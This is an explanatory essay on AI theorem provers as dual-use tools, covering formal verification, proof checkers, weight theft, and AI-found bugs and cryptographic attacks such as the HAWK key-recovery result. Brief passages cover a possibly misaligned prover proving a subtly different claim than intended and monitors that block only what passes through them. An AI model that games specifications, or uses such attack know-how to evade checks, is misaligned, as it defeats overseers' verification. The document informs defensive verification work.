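# AI theorem provers as dual-use models: theft, misuse and the worth of their checked proofs

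## How a checked proof removes the need to trust the AI that wrote it

An AI theorem prover searches for formal proofs, which are written in a logical language so exact that an ordinary computer program can check every step. Some provers do only this, and others are general-purpose language models applied to the task. Mathematicians use them on open problems, and engineers use them to show that software can never do certain harmful things. The skill is dual-use, meaning that it has both protective and harmful uses. A model that can reason through every possible behaviour of a program can also help an attacker look for behaviour the programmers overlooked. Much the same reasoning applies to ciphers and to some of the science behind weapons.

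A proof can be safe to rely on even when the model that found it is dangerous to own, because a separate program, the proof checker, accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of a fixed logic. The danger comes from what else the model can do and who might get hold of it. Checking the proof, however carefully, does not stop the wrong people from getting the model.

### A controller with two valves

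Suppose a chemical plant has two valves, A and B, that feed two liquids into one pipe. The liquids react violently, so the controller must never have both valves open at once. Testing can make an engineer fairly confident that it never will, and a proof can give greater confidence. This example is small enough to give the proof in full.

The engineer begins by describing the controller as a set of states and steps. A state has three parts: $a$, which is 1 if valve A is open and 0 if it is closed; $b$, which does the same for valve B; and a permit $p$, whose value is A, B or none. That makes twelve possible states. The controller starts with both valves closed and the permit at none. For valve A it can take three kinds of step:

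- Grant: if the permit is at none, give it to A.
- Open: if A holds the permit, open valve A.
- Close: if A holds the permit, close valve A and set the permit back to none.

Valve B has the same three. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must never do. Here it is a single line: the controller never reaches a state with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$.

The obvious way to prove this is to show that if the valves are not both open now, they will not both be open after the next step. That attempt fails. In the state $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $p = \text{B}$ only one valve is open, yet the rules allow the controller to open B, and the next state is the forbidden one. The controller never actually gets into that awkward state, but "not both open" is too weak a claim to show it. The proof needs a stronger invariant, a property that holds in every state the controller can reach. This one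 works: an open valve always holds the permit. In symbols,

$$I:\quad (a = 1 \Rightarrow p = \text{A}) \ \text{ and } \ (b = 1 \Rightarrow p = \text{B}).$$

Three checks finish the job.

1. The invariant holds at the start. Both valves are closed, so neither half of $I$ has anything to apply to.
2. Every step preserves it. The controller grants the permit only when nobody holds it, and then, by $I$, both valves are closed, so granting it breaks nothing. It opens A only when A holds the permit, which is what $I$ demands, and B must be closed at that moment because an open B would hold the permit itself. Closing A leaves both valves closed. The steps for B work the same way.
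3. The invariant rules out the bad state. If both valves were open, the permit would have to be A and B at the same time, and it has only one value.

Since the invariant holds at the start and no step breaks it, it holds after any number of steps, even in runs too long for anyone to test.

Five of the twelve states satisfy $I$, and they are the five that the controller can reach. A person could list the reachable states of a system this small, but real software has far too many to list, and finding the right invariant is usually the hard part. An AI prover takes over that search. It may find the invariant through something like insight or by trying ten thousand candidates, but the method doesn't matter because the checker only checks the resulting argument. If the prover proposes "not both open", the second check fails and only time is lost.

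People and provers write such arguments in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq for writing and checking proofs. A proof assistant is a large program with many automation and convenience features. Errors in most of that code do no harm, because every proof still has to pass the kernel, the small trusted core of the checker. Leonardo de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and that a single command rechecks a project with all of them, so a false proof would have to get past every one.

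Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of those kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Consistent means that everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so nobody can use it to derive a contradiction unless set theory already contains one. Using an AI-written kernel to avoid trusting AI is not quite circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. There could still be a fault in the official kernel, or in the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. De Moura reports that Breitner dealt with the compiler problem by having AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proving that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to be in both compilers.

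Checking also takes little computing time. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has about 2.5 million lines that people spent years writing, and Con-leche checks all of it in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to hold in practice: the checker, the specification, and the model of the machine or the world. It does not include the AI that found the proof. In the valve example, the model of the world is the easiest part to get wrong. The rules above treat closing a valve as instantaneous. Suppose that valve A actually takes two seconds to close. The controller starts closing A, passes the permit to B, and opens B a millisecond later, so the liquids meet in the pipe. The proof is still valid, but only for valves that close instantly.

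### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general approach to AI safety from the same ingredients. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier, such as a proof checker, establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the valve example, the states and steps are the world model. The controller could be anything from twenty lines of code to a large neural network, though the network would be far harder to verify.

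The definition sets conditions on each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally decide through collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the danger. To overestimate the danger, an engineer would assume that valve A takes five seconds to close even if the manufacturer promises two.

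The strongest guarantee of this kind is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. For example, each attempt to close a valve might fail with a probability of at most one in a million. If everything else works as described, both valves can be open together only if at least one closing has failed, so the probability of an accident over $n$ closings is at most $n \times 10^{-6}$. Ten closings a day make 3,650 a year, which limits the yearly risk to about 0.37 percent. The risk criteria determine whether that is low enough, and the figure depends on the one in a million being right. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of such a limit, provided that it converges as the verifier gets more computing power.

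They argue against relying on tests because tests can expose failures but cannot show that none are left. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release and whose precautions users got around within a day. A driverless car that completes a million miles without intervention gives some evidence about the next million, but only if other drivers keep behaving as before. The argument is strongest when someone is trying to cause a failure. Testers try a sample of inputs and hope it is representative, but an attacker needs only one input they missed and may be better at searching than they were.

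### What the independence claim covers

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that people can validate an AI's safety proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". Alignment is the degree to which an AI's behaviour fits what people want from it, and an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can check it by multiplying, without trusting the person who told them. Likewise, no prover, however capable, can get a false theorem past a sound checker, though a badly aligned one can still fail to deliver a proof or deliver a useless one.

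The practical form of the idea is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications, and the recipient can check the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of such software into four tasks: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. They would give most of this work to AI but leave the specification to humans, who may use AI to help make it complete.

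In 2023, relying on a checked proof instead of trusting the AI was mostly a proposal. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote and verified a collection of low-level security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The proofs show that each program meets its specification, no matter who or what wrote the code. The cost of this assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, which makes more software worth verifying.

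A checked proof seems to remove the need to trust the AI that wrote it, but only on the question of whether the proof is valid. Someone who receives an AI's proof that a system is safe still has to ask whether the statement it proves is the one that matters, and who else can use the prover.

A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, so readers don't need to trust the AI that wrote it on that point, as long as the checker has no exploitable bugs. AI agents found such bugs in Lean's official kernel in 2026.

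People must still judge whether the proved statement is the right one. The danger is greatest when the AI writes specifications as well as proofs, since it can then prove something slightly different from what its users intended. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that the verifier's acceptance alone does not then establish that the agent kept to the intended claim. In the system it presents, CryptoProver, people supply the top-level contracts, which set out what the library's functions must do for the programs that call them, and a trusted library of basic mathematical facts. The agent fills in the specifications and proofs between the two, and a separate tool, Verus, checks the result. Working this way, CryptoProver took hours to produce a new proof for a cryptographic library that Signal uses, without any change to the running code. A wrong statement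 can still go undetected. *The Prover Is the Judge* includes among its defects a key derivation with transposed parts that passed every check.

The independence claim has no bearing on who else can use the prover. An AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. A thief who does so has the same prover as the plant's engineers and can ask it anything. The valve proof stays valid after the theft, but it does not protect unverified systems, which are the majority.

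Tegmark and Omohundro set provable cybersecurity as an early challenge, partly so that outsiders cannot break into computers to steal or exploit powerful AI. They also argue that provable safety can eliminate misuse altogether, even of a model that its developer has released to everyone. That argument relies on a different mechanism, chips that refuse to run any program without a proof that it complies with agreed standards. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to adopt such chips, and until they do, a stolen model can run without restriction on ordinary ones.

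### The present scale: AlphaProof Code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind and Google, presents the largest demonstration so far on widely used security software. It proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which is the encryption scheme used by Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Earlier work on such protocols mostly covered only the design, but these proofs cover the compiled program, down to the individual machine instructions.

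Researchers and a mix of AI models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications in Lean. Human experts reviewed every one, according to the Google DeepMind announcement that Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The team also needed a formal description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design. Agents running on the model Gemini Carbon then searched for proofs without human guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

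Working on machine code makes the proofs much longer and adds the description of the processor to the trusted base, where an error would do the same kind of damage as the slow valve. But the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because if it had introduced a fault when translating the source code, the proofs would have had to cover the faulty instructions.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. That is about 250 lines of proof for every line that a person has to trust. A commenter on Schneier's post asked who was going to read it all, and estimated that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. By that measure the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, but nobody needs to read them because the kernel checks them. The trusted part would fill fewer than three, which is still a lot of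 dense text to search for a wrong definition.

The agents also audited the finished work and marked about one percent of the codebase for a second look by humans. This saves a lot of time, but it again requires a little trust in the AI, since an agent could miss a definition that needed attention. That risk is smaller here because experts had already reviewed all the specifications. The project took four weeks.

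The theorems cover the handshake by which two devices agree on their first secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as a conversation goes on. Among other things, they establish forward secrecy (old messages stay secret if a key leaks later) and post-compromise security (protection returns after an attacker has had temporary access). *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team verified only one-to-one messaging, in a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The proofs about message exchange concern attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the underlying ciphers are sound. A separate, more abstract proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) lists what the theorems leave out: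 the phone apps, group chats, key generation, use across several devices, and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). The theorems also do not rule out an attacker reading messages off an unlocked phone.

Google called the method computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri, the report's first author, said there was "a long distance to go" before it could scale to all the world's software. Size is also becoming a problem for the checkers. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of rechecking proofs with independent kernels does not scale to that size.

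Outsiders can still recheck the proofs, even at 6.5 million lines. Google DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs, so anyone who doubts them can run them through Lean without access to Gemini Carbon.

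## Why the search for a safety proof also finds attacks

An engineer who asks a prover to show that a program is safe usually doesn't know yet whether it is. If the program has a flaw, no proof exists, and a good search for a proof gets stuck at the flaw. So a request for a safety proof can instead produce a description of where to attack the program.

### A parser that accepts one length too many

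A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data and works out its structure. Suppose a parser reads the first byte of each message as a length $n$, from 0 to 255, and rejects the message if $n$ is more than 64. Otherwise it copies the next $n$ bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with positions 0 to 63, and writes an end marker at position $n$. The programmer made sure the text would fit but forgot that the marker also needs room.

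The specification is that the parser never writes outside the buffer. Copying the text is harmless, because its last byte lands at position $n - 1$, which is at most 63. For the marker, the prover has to show that every accepted length is a valid position:

$$\forall n \in \{0, \dots, 255\}:\quad n \le 64 \;\Rightarrow\; n \le 63.$$

The parser stays within its buffer for every length except 64, so the proof fails there. The failed case also shows how to attack the parser. A message that begins with the byte 64, followed by any 64 bytes, makes the parser write one byte past the end of the buffer. If the program has memory checks switched on, it crashes.

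A test that picks $n$ uniformly at random hits the fault once in 256 tries on average. It needs 178 tries for a better than even chance of finding it, and about 2 percent of testers would still miss it after 1,000. If the length took up four bytes instead of one, the chance per try would drop to one in 4.3 billion, and an even chance would take about 3 billion tries. The prover's task would hardly change, because it would work on the same line with a larger range for $n$ and get stuck at the same value. Practical testing tools try values near a limit early, so they would probably catch this fault. They have more trouble when a failure needs an unusual combination of values or a very large input.

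One repair is to accept lengths only up to 63. The prover then has to show that $n \le 63$ implies $n \le 63$, and since a byte is never negative, every accepted length is a valid position. This proof covers all 256 values at once. Adding a 65th position to the buffer would also work, and would keep the parser compatible with anyone who sends messages of exactly 64 bytes. Rejecting every message would also satisfy the specification, with a short proof, but would make the parser useless.

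### Safety and its negation

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put the relation between proofs and attacks into exact form. They write $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ when program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has violated its specification. The number of steps is there so that the question always has an answer: run the program for $s$ steps and look. The two claims that matter are then

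$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\, \exists s\; \mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s).$$

"Unsafe" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, meaning that some object passes a check that is certain to finish. Its exact negation, "safe", is a $\Pi_1$ statement, meaning that every object fails that check. The letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product, and the 1 means that the statement has a single block of such quantifiers.

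One example proves a $\Sigma_1$ statement. For the faulty parser, the example is $x$, a message of length 64, together with the number of steps the parser takes to reach the bad write. A $\Pi_1$ statement covers every case, so passed tests prove it only if they are known to include all of them. This is possible for the parser, since only the length affects where the writes land and there are just 256 lengths. Testing every length would amount to a proof. But a program that accepts files of up to 64 megabytes has more than $2^{500,000,000}$ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Kang and Kim point out that real computers have finite memory and could in principle be checked state by state, but they have too many states for this to be practical.

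A proof covers all of those inputs without checking them one by one, usually by using an invariant, as in the valve proof. But the statement that a proof of $P$'s safety exists is $\Sigma_1$, because one proof settles it and a proof checker can confirm that proof in finite time. The defender's search therefore has the same form as the attacker's. The defender proposes proofs and the attacker proposes inputs, and both check each candidate and keep those that pass.

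For any given program there are three possibilities:

- The program is unsafe. An attacker who works through every input will eventually find an exploit, and the defender will never find a proof, provided that the logic is consistent.
- The program is safe and has a proof. The defender can find it, and the attacker searches in vain.
- The program is safe but has no proof in the logic that the defender uses. Both can search forever.

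If the search for a safety proof and the search for an attack both run for a month without a result, we still cannot tell whether the system is safe. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that they can prove it safe before deploying it, instead of building it first and hoping to find a proof later.

### What a better proposer changes

Kang and Kim use the term "proposer" for whatever suggests the candidates. It might be a program that goes through all inputs in order, or an AI model that has learned from every exploit ever written. They prove that a better proposer changes which candidates come first but not which questions the search can settle.

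The argument concerns a search that stops after a fixed number of candidates, which may depend on the program. Its "yes, this program is unsafe" is always right, because the check has confirmed an actual violation. But it must wrongly answer "no" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the proposer is. If there were only finitely many such programs, someone could list them in a table, look each new program up there and otherwise trust the search. That would correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which no procedure can do.

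The faulty parser helps to show why no procedure can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. If another computation that violates nothing itself runs first, and the parser starts only when that computation ends, then the combined program is unsafe if and only if the computation ends. A perfect safety sorter could therefore tell, for every possible computation, whether it will ever end. Alan Turing in effect proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

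For defenders, this means that a powerful model's failure to break a program is not a guarantee, and a still more powerful model would not make it one. Nor can any model find an exploit in a program that really is safe. (Whether a checked proof makes the deployed system safe depends on four further conditions, such as an adequate specification.)

The result is less reassuring about misuse than it may sound, because it concerns what a search can settle across all programs, while attackers work on particular programs with limited time and money. In the four-byte version of the parser, a random proposer needs billions of tries, and a good one may try 64 first. In Kang and Kim's terms, the good proposer only changes the order of candidates, but that can turn an impractical attack into one that takes a minute. They acknowledge that a better proposer answers more questions within a given budget.

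A defender who surrounds an unproved program with a monitor that blocks forbidden steps may still need a proof. Kang and Kim argue that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. Someone still has to show that every way out of the program passes through the monitor. If the ways out are few, an engineer can list and check them. If there are too many to list, the defender again has to prove a statement about every case, this time about the monitor.

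### How a prover closes in on a flaw

In practice, the search for a proof also helps the search for an attack. When a proof step fails, the prover gets a description of the situation in which it fails and has to find out whether the program can ever reach that situation.

In the earlier examples, the first attempt at the valve proof failed in a state that the controller can never reach, so the proof needed a stronger invariant. The parser proof failed at $n = 64$, which the parser does accept, so the program itself needed a change. To tell the cases apart, the prover reasons backwards from the bad situation, working out step by step what must have happened before it. If a chain of steps leads back to a permitted starting point, it describes an attack. If no chain reaches such a point, the reasons why each one fails belong in the proof.

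Proving that software is safe requires working out whether any input can lead to a bad state. An attacker who suspects that a certain line of code is vulnerable has to work out how to reach it, which is the same problem. It is therefore hard to imagine a model that is excellent at proving real software safe but hopeless at finding the inputs that make it fail. Such a model would have to be good at discovering why bad states are unreachable, yet unable to detect when they can be reached.

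### Proofs and bugs in 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried to prove software secure on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

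The project started from existing tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether one makes it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source software, using a fuzz harness for each project, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the Anthropic and Theorem pipeline, OSS-Verify, turns such a test into a theorem:

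1. It compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For code in C and C++ it adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Without them, the parser's stray byte might go unnoticed.
2. It combines that program with a formal description of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the specification automatically. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program must end normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code).
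3. A Claude agent searches for a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent comes across a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new specification for the patched program, and the agent has to prove that one.

Finding bugs is therefore a normal part of finishing a proof. The fourth step also allows repairs that make the parser reject every message. To discourage them, the scoring penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. For the parser, that would mean proving that the change from 64 to 63 affects only messages of length 64. The team also logged and audited every patch.

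The agents worked on 239 harness entry points across the 123 libraries and wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). For comparison, experts took around twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core, by hand. A typical OSS-Verify proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions (OpenNET, 2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*), or about 33 lines per instruction.

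The agents also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, in libraries that had already been through a good deal of automated testing with OSS-Fuzz. Lim and colleagues mention some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow, the same kind of fault as the parser's, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132.

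Each proof covers a single-threaded program for RISC-V, with all its libraries built in. The 64-megabyte limit is only a setting, and the team can raise it, but the agent must then repeat the proof. Extending the work to other processors takes more effort, but it has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on 64-bit x86, a processor family that is harder to describe formally than RISC-V and much more common.

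When the agent proves a RISC-V program safe, defenders can't rely on that proof for the version of the same library on a laptop, because the compiler has produced different instructions. But a mistake in the library's source code will usually be in both versions, so a bug found on RISC-V is often useful to an attacker on other machines.

Lim and colleagues also object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification, since its author only wanted a convenient way to feed random bytes to the library. Their example is a library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and this can be proved never to crash. But suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes, reads 40, then requests another 40 when only 24 are left. The library checks the request against the total size instead of what remains, so it copies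 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but it covers only a single read, and any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Their remedy is a harness that can make any permitted sequence of calls in any order. They built such harnesses for 29 of the libraries, raising the average share of a library's functions that the harness calls from 22.1 to 89.3 percent. The new harnesses are harder to prove safe because the invariant must hold through sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues released them as open challenges for provers, but anyone can use them for fuzzing straight away, and the researchers found new bugs that way. A better description of correct use therefore helped find attacks before anyone had used it to prove a library safe.

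### From a stuck proof to a working attack

A proof can fail when nothing is wrong with the program, so it is too early to conclude that a prover is a weapon. Suppose the programmer repairs the parser by clearing the two highest bits of $n$, which always leaves a number from 0 to 63. A prover with no rules for operations on single bits could not complete the proof, although the parser is now safe and no harmful input exists.

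The property itself may also be wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that read the code and documentation of Python packages, guessed properties that ought to hold and searched for inputs that violated them. It wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them by hand and judged that 56 percent were valid bugs and 32 percent were both valid and worth reporting to the developers. In one report, the agent flagged a function for the date of Easter because it sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The counterexample was real, but the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because of a difference between calendars.

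Such false alarms take less of an attacker's time than a defender's. Maaz and colleagues had human experts spend an average of an hour checking each report they sent out for expert review, so as not to burden volunteers with mistakes. An attacker with a copy of the target can run the input to see whether it works, and doesn't care why a candidate failed.

The opposite error, in which a false claim becomes provable, matters only to the defender. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to formalize the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. The system made $x$ a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the assumption was impossible and the false claim became provable. A defender who makes this sort of mistake in a specification gets a valid proof and keeps the bug. The attacker doesn't need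 the specification, because an attack can be tested on the running program.

Even a real violation may be far from a useful attack. In Kang and Kim's sense, the message of length 64 is already an exploit, since the specification forbids any write outside the buffer. An intruder wants to violate a different specification, such as "a message from outside never runs as code". The parser's fault lets them change one byte, but they choose neither its location nor its new value. The change has no effect if the byte is unused padding, but it may nearly complete the attack if the byte holds a flag that marks the user as an administrator. Getting from the crash to control of the machine takes knowledge of how the program arranges its memory, and often a second bug. Proving that no crash can happen doesn't directly exercise that skill, although general-purpose models may have it anyway. Anthropic writes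 in its verification report that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software.

Attackers may not need a prover. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic said the model read the code much as a human researcher would, for example by looking at past fixes and searching for similar mistakes that nobody had fixed. Some of the flaws had gone undetected for decades, in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years.

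A program with a logic bug breaks the rules it is supposed to follow but doesn't crash. For example, a banking program might accept a transfer of minus 100 dollars and so take money from the recipient. A fuzzer won't detect this, because it needs a general sign of failure, and here the sign depends on what the program is for. In Kang and Kim's terms, nobody has supplied $\mathrm{Viol}$. A formal specification would supply it, so formal methods ought to have their best chance with logic bugs. But when *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), by Anthropic's security researchers, compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, the simplest methods worked best. An attacker may get further by just asking a strong model to look for mistakes than by building an elaborate system around it.

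Some evidence on the other side comes from the blockchain Monad. According to a one-line summary on the link site backlist, leading models missed bugs in the C++ code that executes Monad's transactions when they did an ordinary review, but found them when asked to construct Rocq proofs about the code. Before work moved on to that code, a team had proved in Rocq that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The team's account on category.xyz says this earlier proof was about a model of the design and took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less help. Tolmach and Klaus warn against trusting unreviewed specifications, but they also regard formalisation as a very effective way to find bugs, because it requires assumptions to be stated explicitly. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had a model formalise one of the company's software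 kits in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

These findings are compatible if a model can find the easy bugs by reading the code but needs to work through a proof to find some of the remaining ones. In that case, proof-writing would help an attacker most against software that others have already searched carefully, which tends to be the software that many people depend on. Against other software, a thief would have little reason to ask a stolen prover for proofs, because the reasoning ability that lets it write them would be enough to find the bugs.

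## Mathematical models that break cryptography

When a prover finds the bug in the parser, the programmer changes one number, and the prover can then show that the repaired program stays inside its buffer. A prover can help find and fix bugs in encryption code in the same way, but not every weakness in encryption can be repaired like this. Encryption also depends on certain mathematical problems taking too long to solve, and cryptographers have not proved that they do. If a model finds a fast way to solve one of them, every message that relies on that problem is exposed, even if the software that sent it has been proved correct.

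### A proof with an "if" in it

Two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. The classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, dates from 1976, and a toy version shows what it depends on. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 101 and 2. Alice secretly picks 9, computes $2^9 = 512$, and sends Bob the remainder after division by 101, which is 7. Bob secretly picks 13, does the same calculation, and sends Alice 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power 9, and Bob raises 7 to the power 13. After dividing by 101, both have the remainder 75, which is their key.

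An eavesdropper has seen 101, 2, 7 and 11, but not 75. The obvious attack is to try exponents until one gives 7, which here succeeds on the ninth try. Real systems use numbers too large for this search to finish in practice, but a cleverer method might. Bhargavan (2024), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, notes that all protocols of this kind rely on a hardness assumption, the belief that a particular problem has no fast solution. An outright proof of hardness would be a major result because it would imply that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution.

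So cryptographers prove something conditional. They show how to turn any successful attacker on the protocol into a solver for the hard problem. A typical theorem has the form

$$\Pr[\text{attacker breaks the protocol}] \;\le\; q \cdot \Pr[\text{solver succeeds}] + \delta,$$

where $q$ is the number of conversations, the solver takes about as long as the attacker, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for accidents such as two random numbers coinciding. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ conversations, about a million, and no solver that runs in a reasonable time succeeds with a probability above $2^{-80}$. Then the attacker's chance is at most $2^{-60}$ plus $\delta$, and $2^{-60}$ is less than one in a quintillion.

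Suppose a model discovers a fast method that always works. The solver's probability of success rises to 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality becomes more than a million. The inequality is still true, since no probability exceeds 1, and a proof checker would still accept the proof, but the bound no longer limits the attacker.

The AlphaProof Code proofs for Signal assume that the underlying ciphers are sound. Chaudhuri and colleagues divide the proofs into symbolic and computational ones. A symbolic proof treats a cipher as a perfect lock that only the key can open. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited time, so it needs an explicit assumption about what such a program cannot do.

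Diffie–Hellman is one of the building blocks of Signal's handshake. A separate project, the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Cryptographic assumptions*, states in Lean the Gap Diffie–Hellman assumption that the handshake relies on. Under this assumption, computing the shared key remains hard even for someone with a helper who can tell whether a proposed key is the right one. In the toy example, the helper would answer yes to 75 and no to everything else. The Lean code declares the assumption as "opaque", which means that proofs can refer to it by name but can't use its definition. A prover can therefore use the assumption as a premise, but has no definition from which to prove or refute it.

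A hardness assumption is therefore part of the trusted base, as is the description of the processor. Engineers can test that description against a real chip, but their evidence for a hardness assumption is mainly that people have tried to solve the problem and failed. Kang and Kim's point about unsuccessful searches applies here too, because the assumption covers every possible method, and no number of failed attempts can prove it.

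AlphaProof Code can detect faulty code. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports a test in which the team put two real, long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the buggy version was insecure. Such a test would not reveal a fast method for solving the Diffie–Hellman problem, because the code would still work as its designers intended.

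### HAWK: 60 hours against two years of review

In July 2026 Anthropic published the first prominent results of using a strong general-purpose model to look for flaws in the mathematics of cryptography rather than in the code. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found bugs in major cryptographic libraries, all of them programming mistakes. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the same model could also find flaws in the algorithms themselves.

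The more serious finding concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can produce it. In 2022 NIST, the US standards institute, opened a competition for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK is a candidate and had reached the third round after two years of expert review.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular patterns of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK hides a simple lattice behind a complicated description, and a forger has to recover the simple lattice. Some lattices have symmetries, called automorphisms, that make this easier. Graph paper, for example, lands exactly on itself after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism in HAWK's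 lattice could use it for an attack, but they had not settled whether that was possible. Mythos Preview found a way to do so.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. If the new attack takes three hours on some machine, the old one would take about 23,000 years on the same machine. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, since the number of operations still grows exponentially with the size of the key. But the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's small size was much of its appeal.

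The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Several agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. A thief with a copy of the model would need the computing power to run it and someone with roughly that background.

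### A faster attack on seven rounds of AES

AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, in which both sides share the same key. Its 128-bit version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Researchers often attack weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on the seven-round version.

The attack belongs to a family called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose a cipher encrypts in two stages, each with its own 20-bit key. Trying every pair of keys takes $2^{40}$ attempts, about a trillion. But an attacker who knows one message and its encryption can run the first stage forwards with each of the million possible first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then runs the second stage backwards with each of the million second keys and looks for a match in the table. This takes about two million steps,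 plus enough memory to hold a large table.

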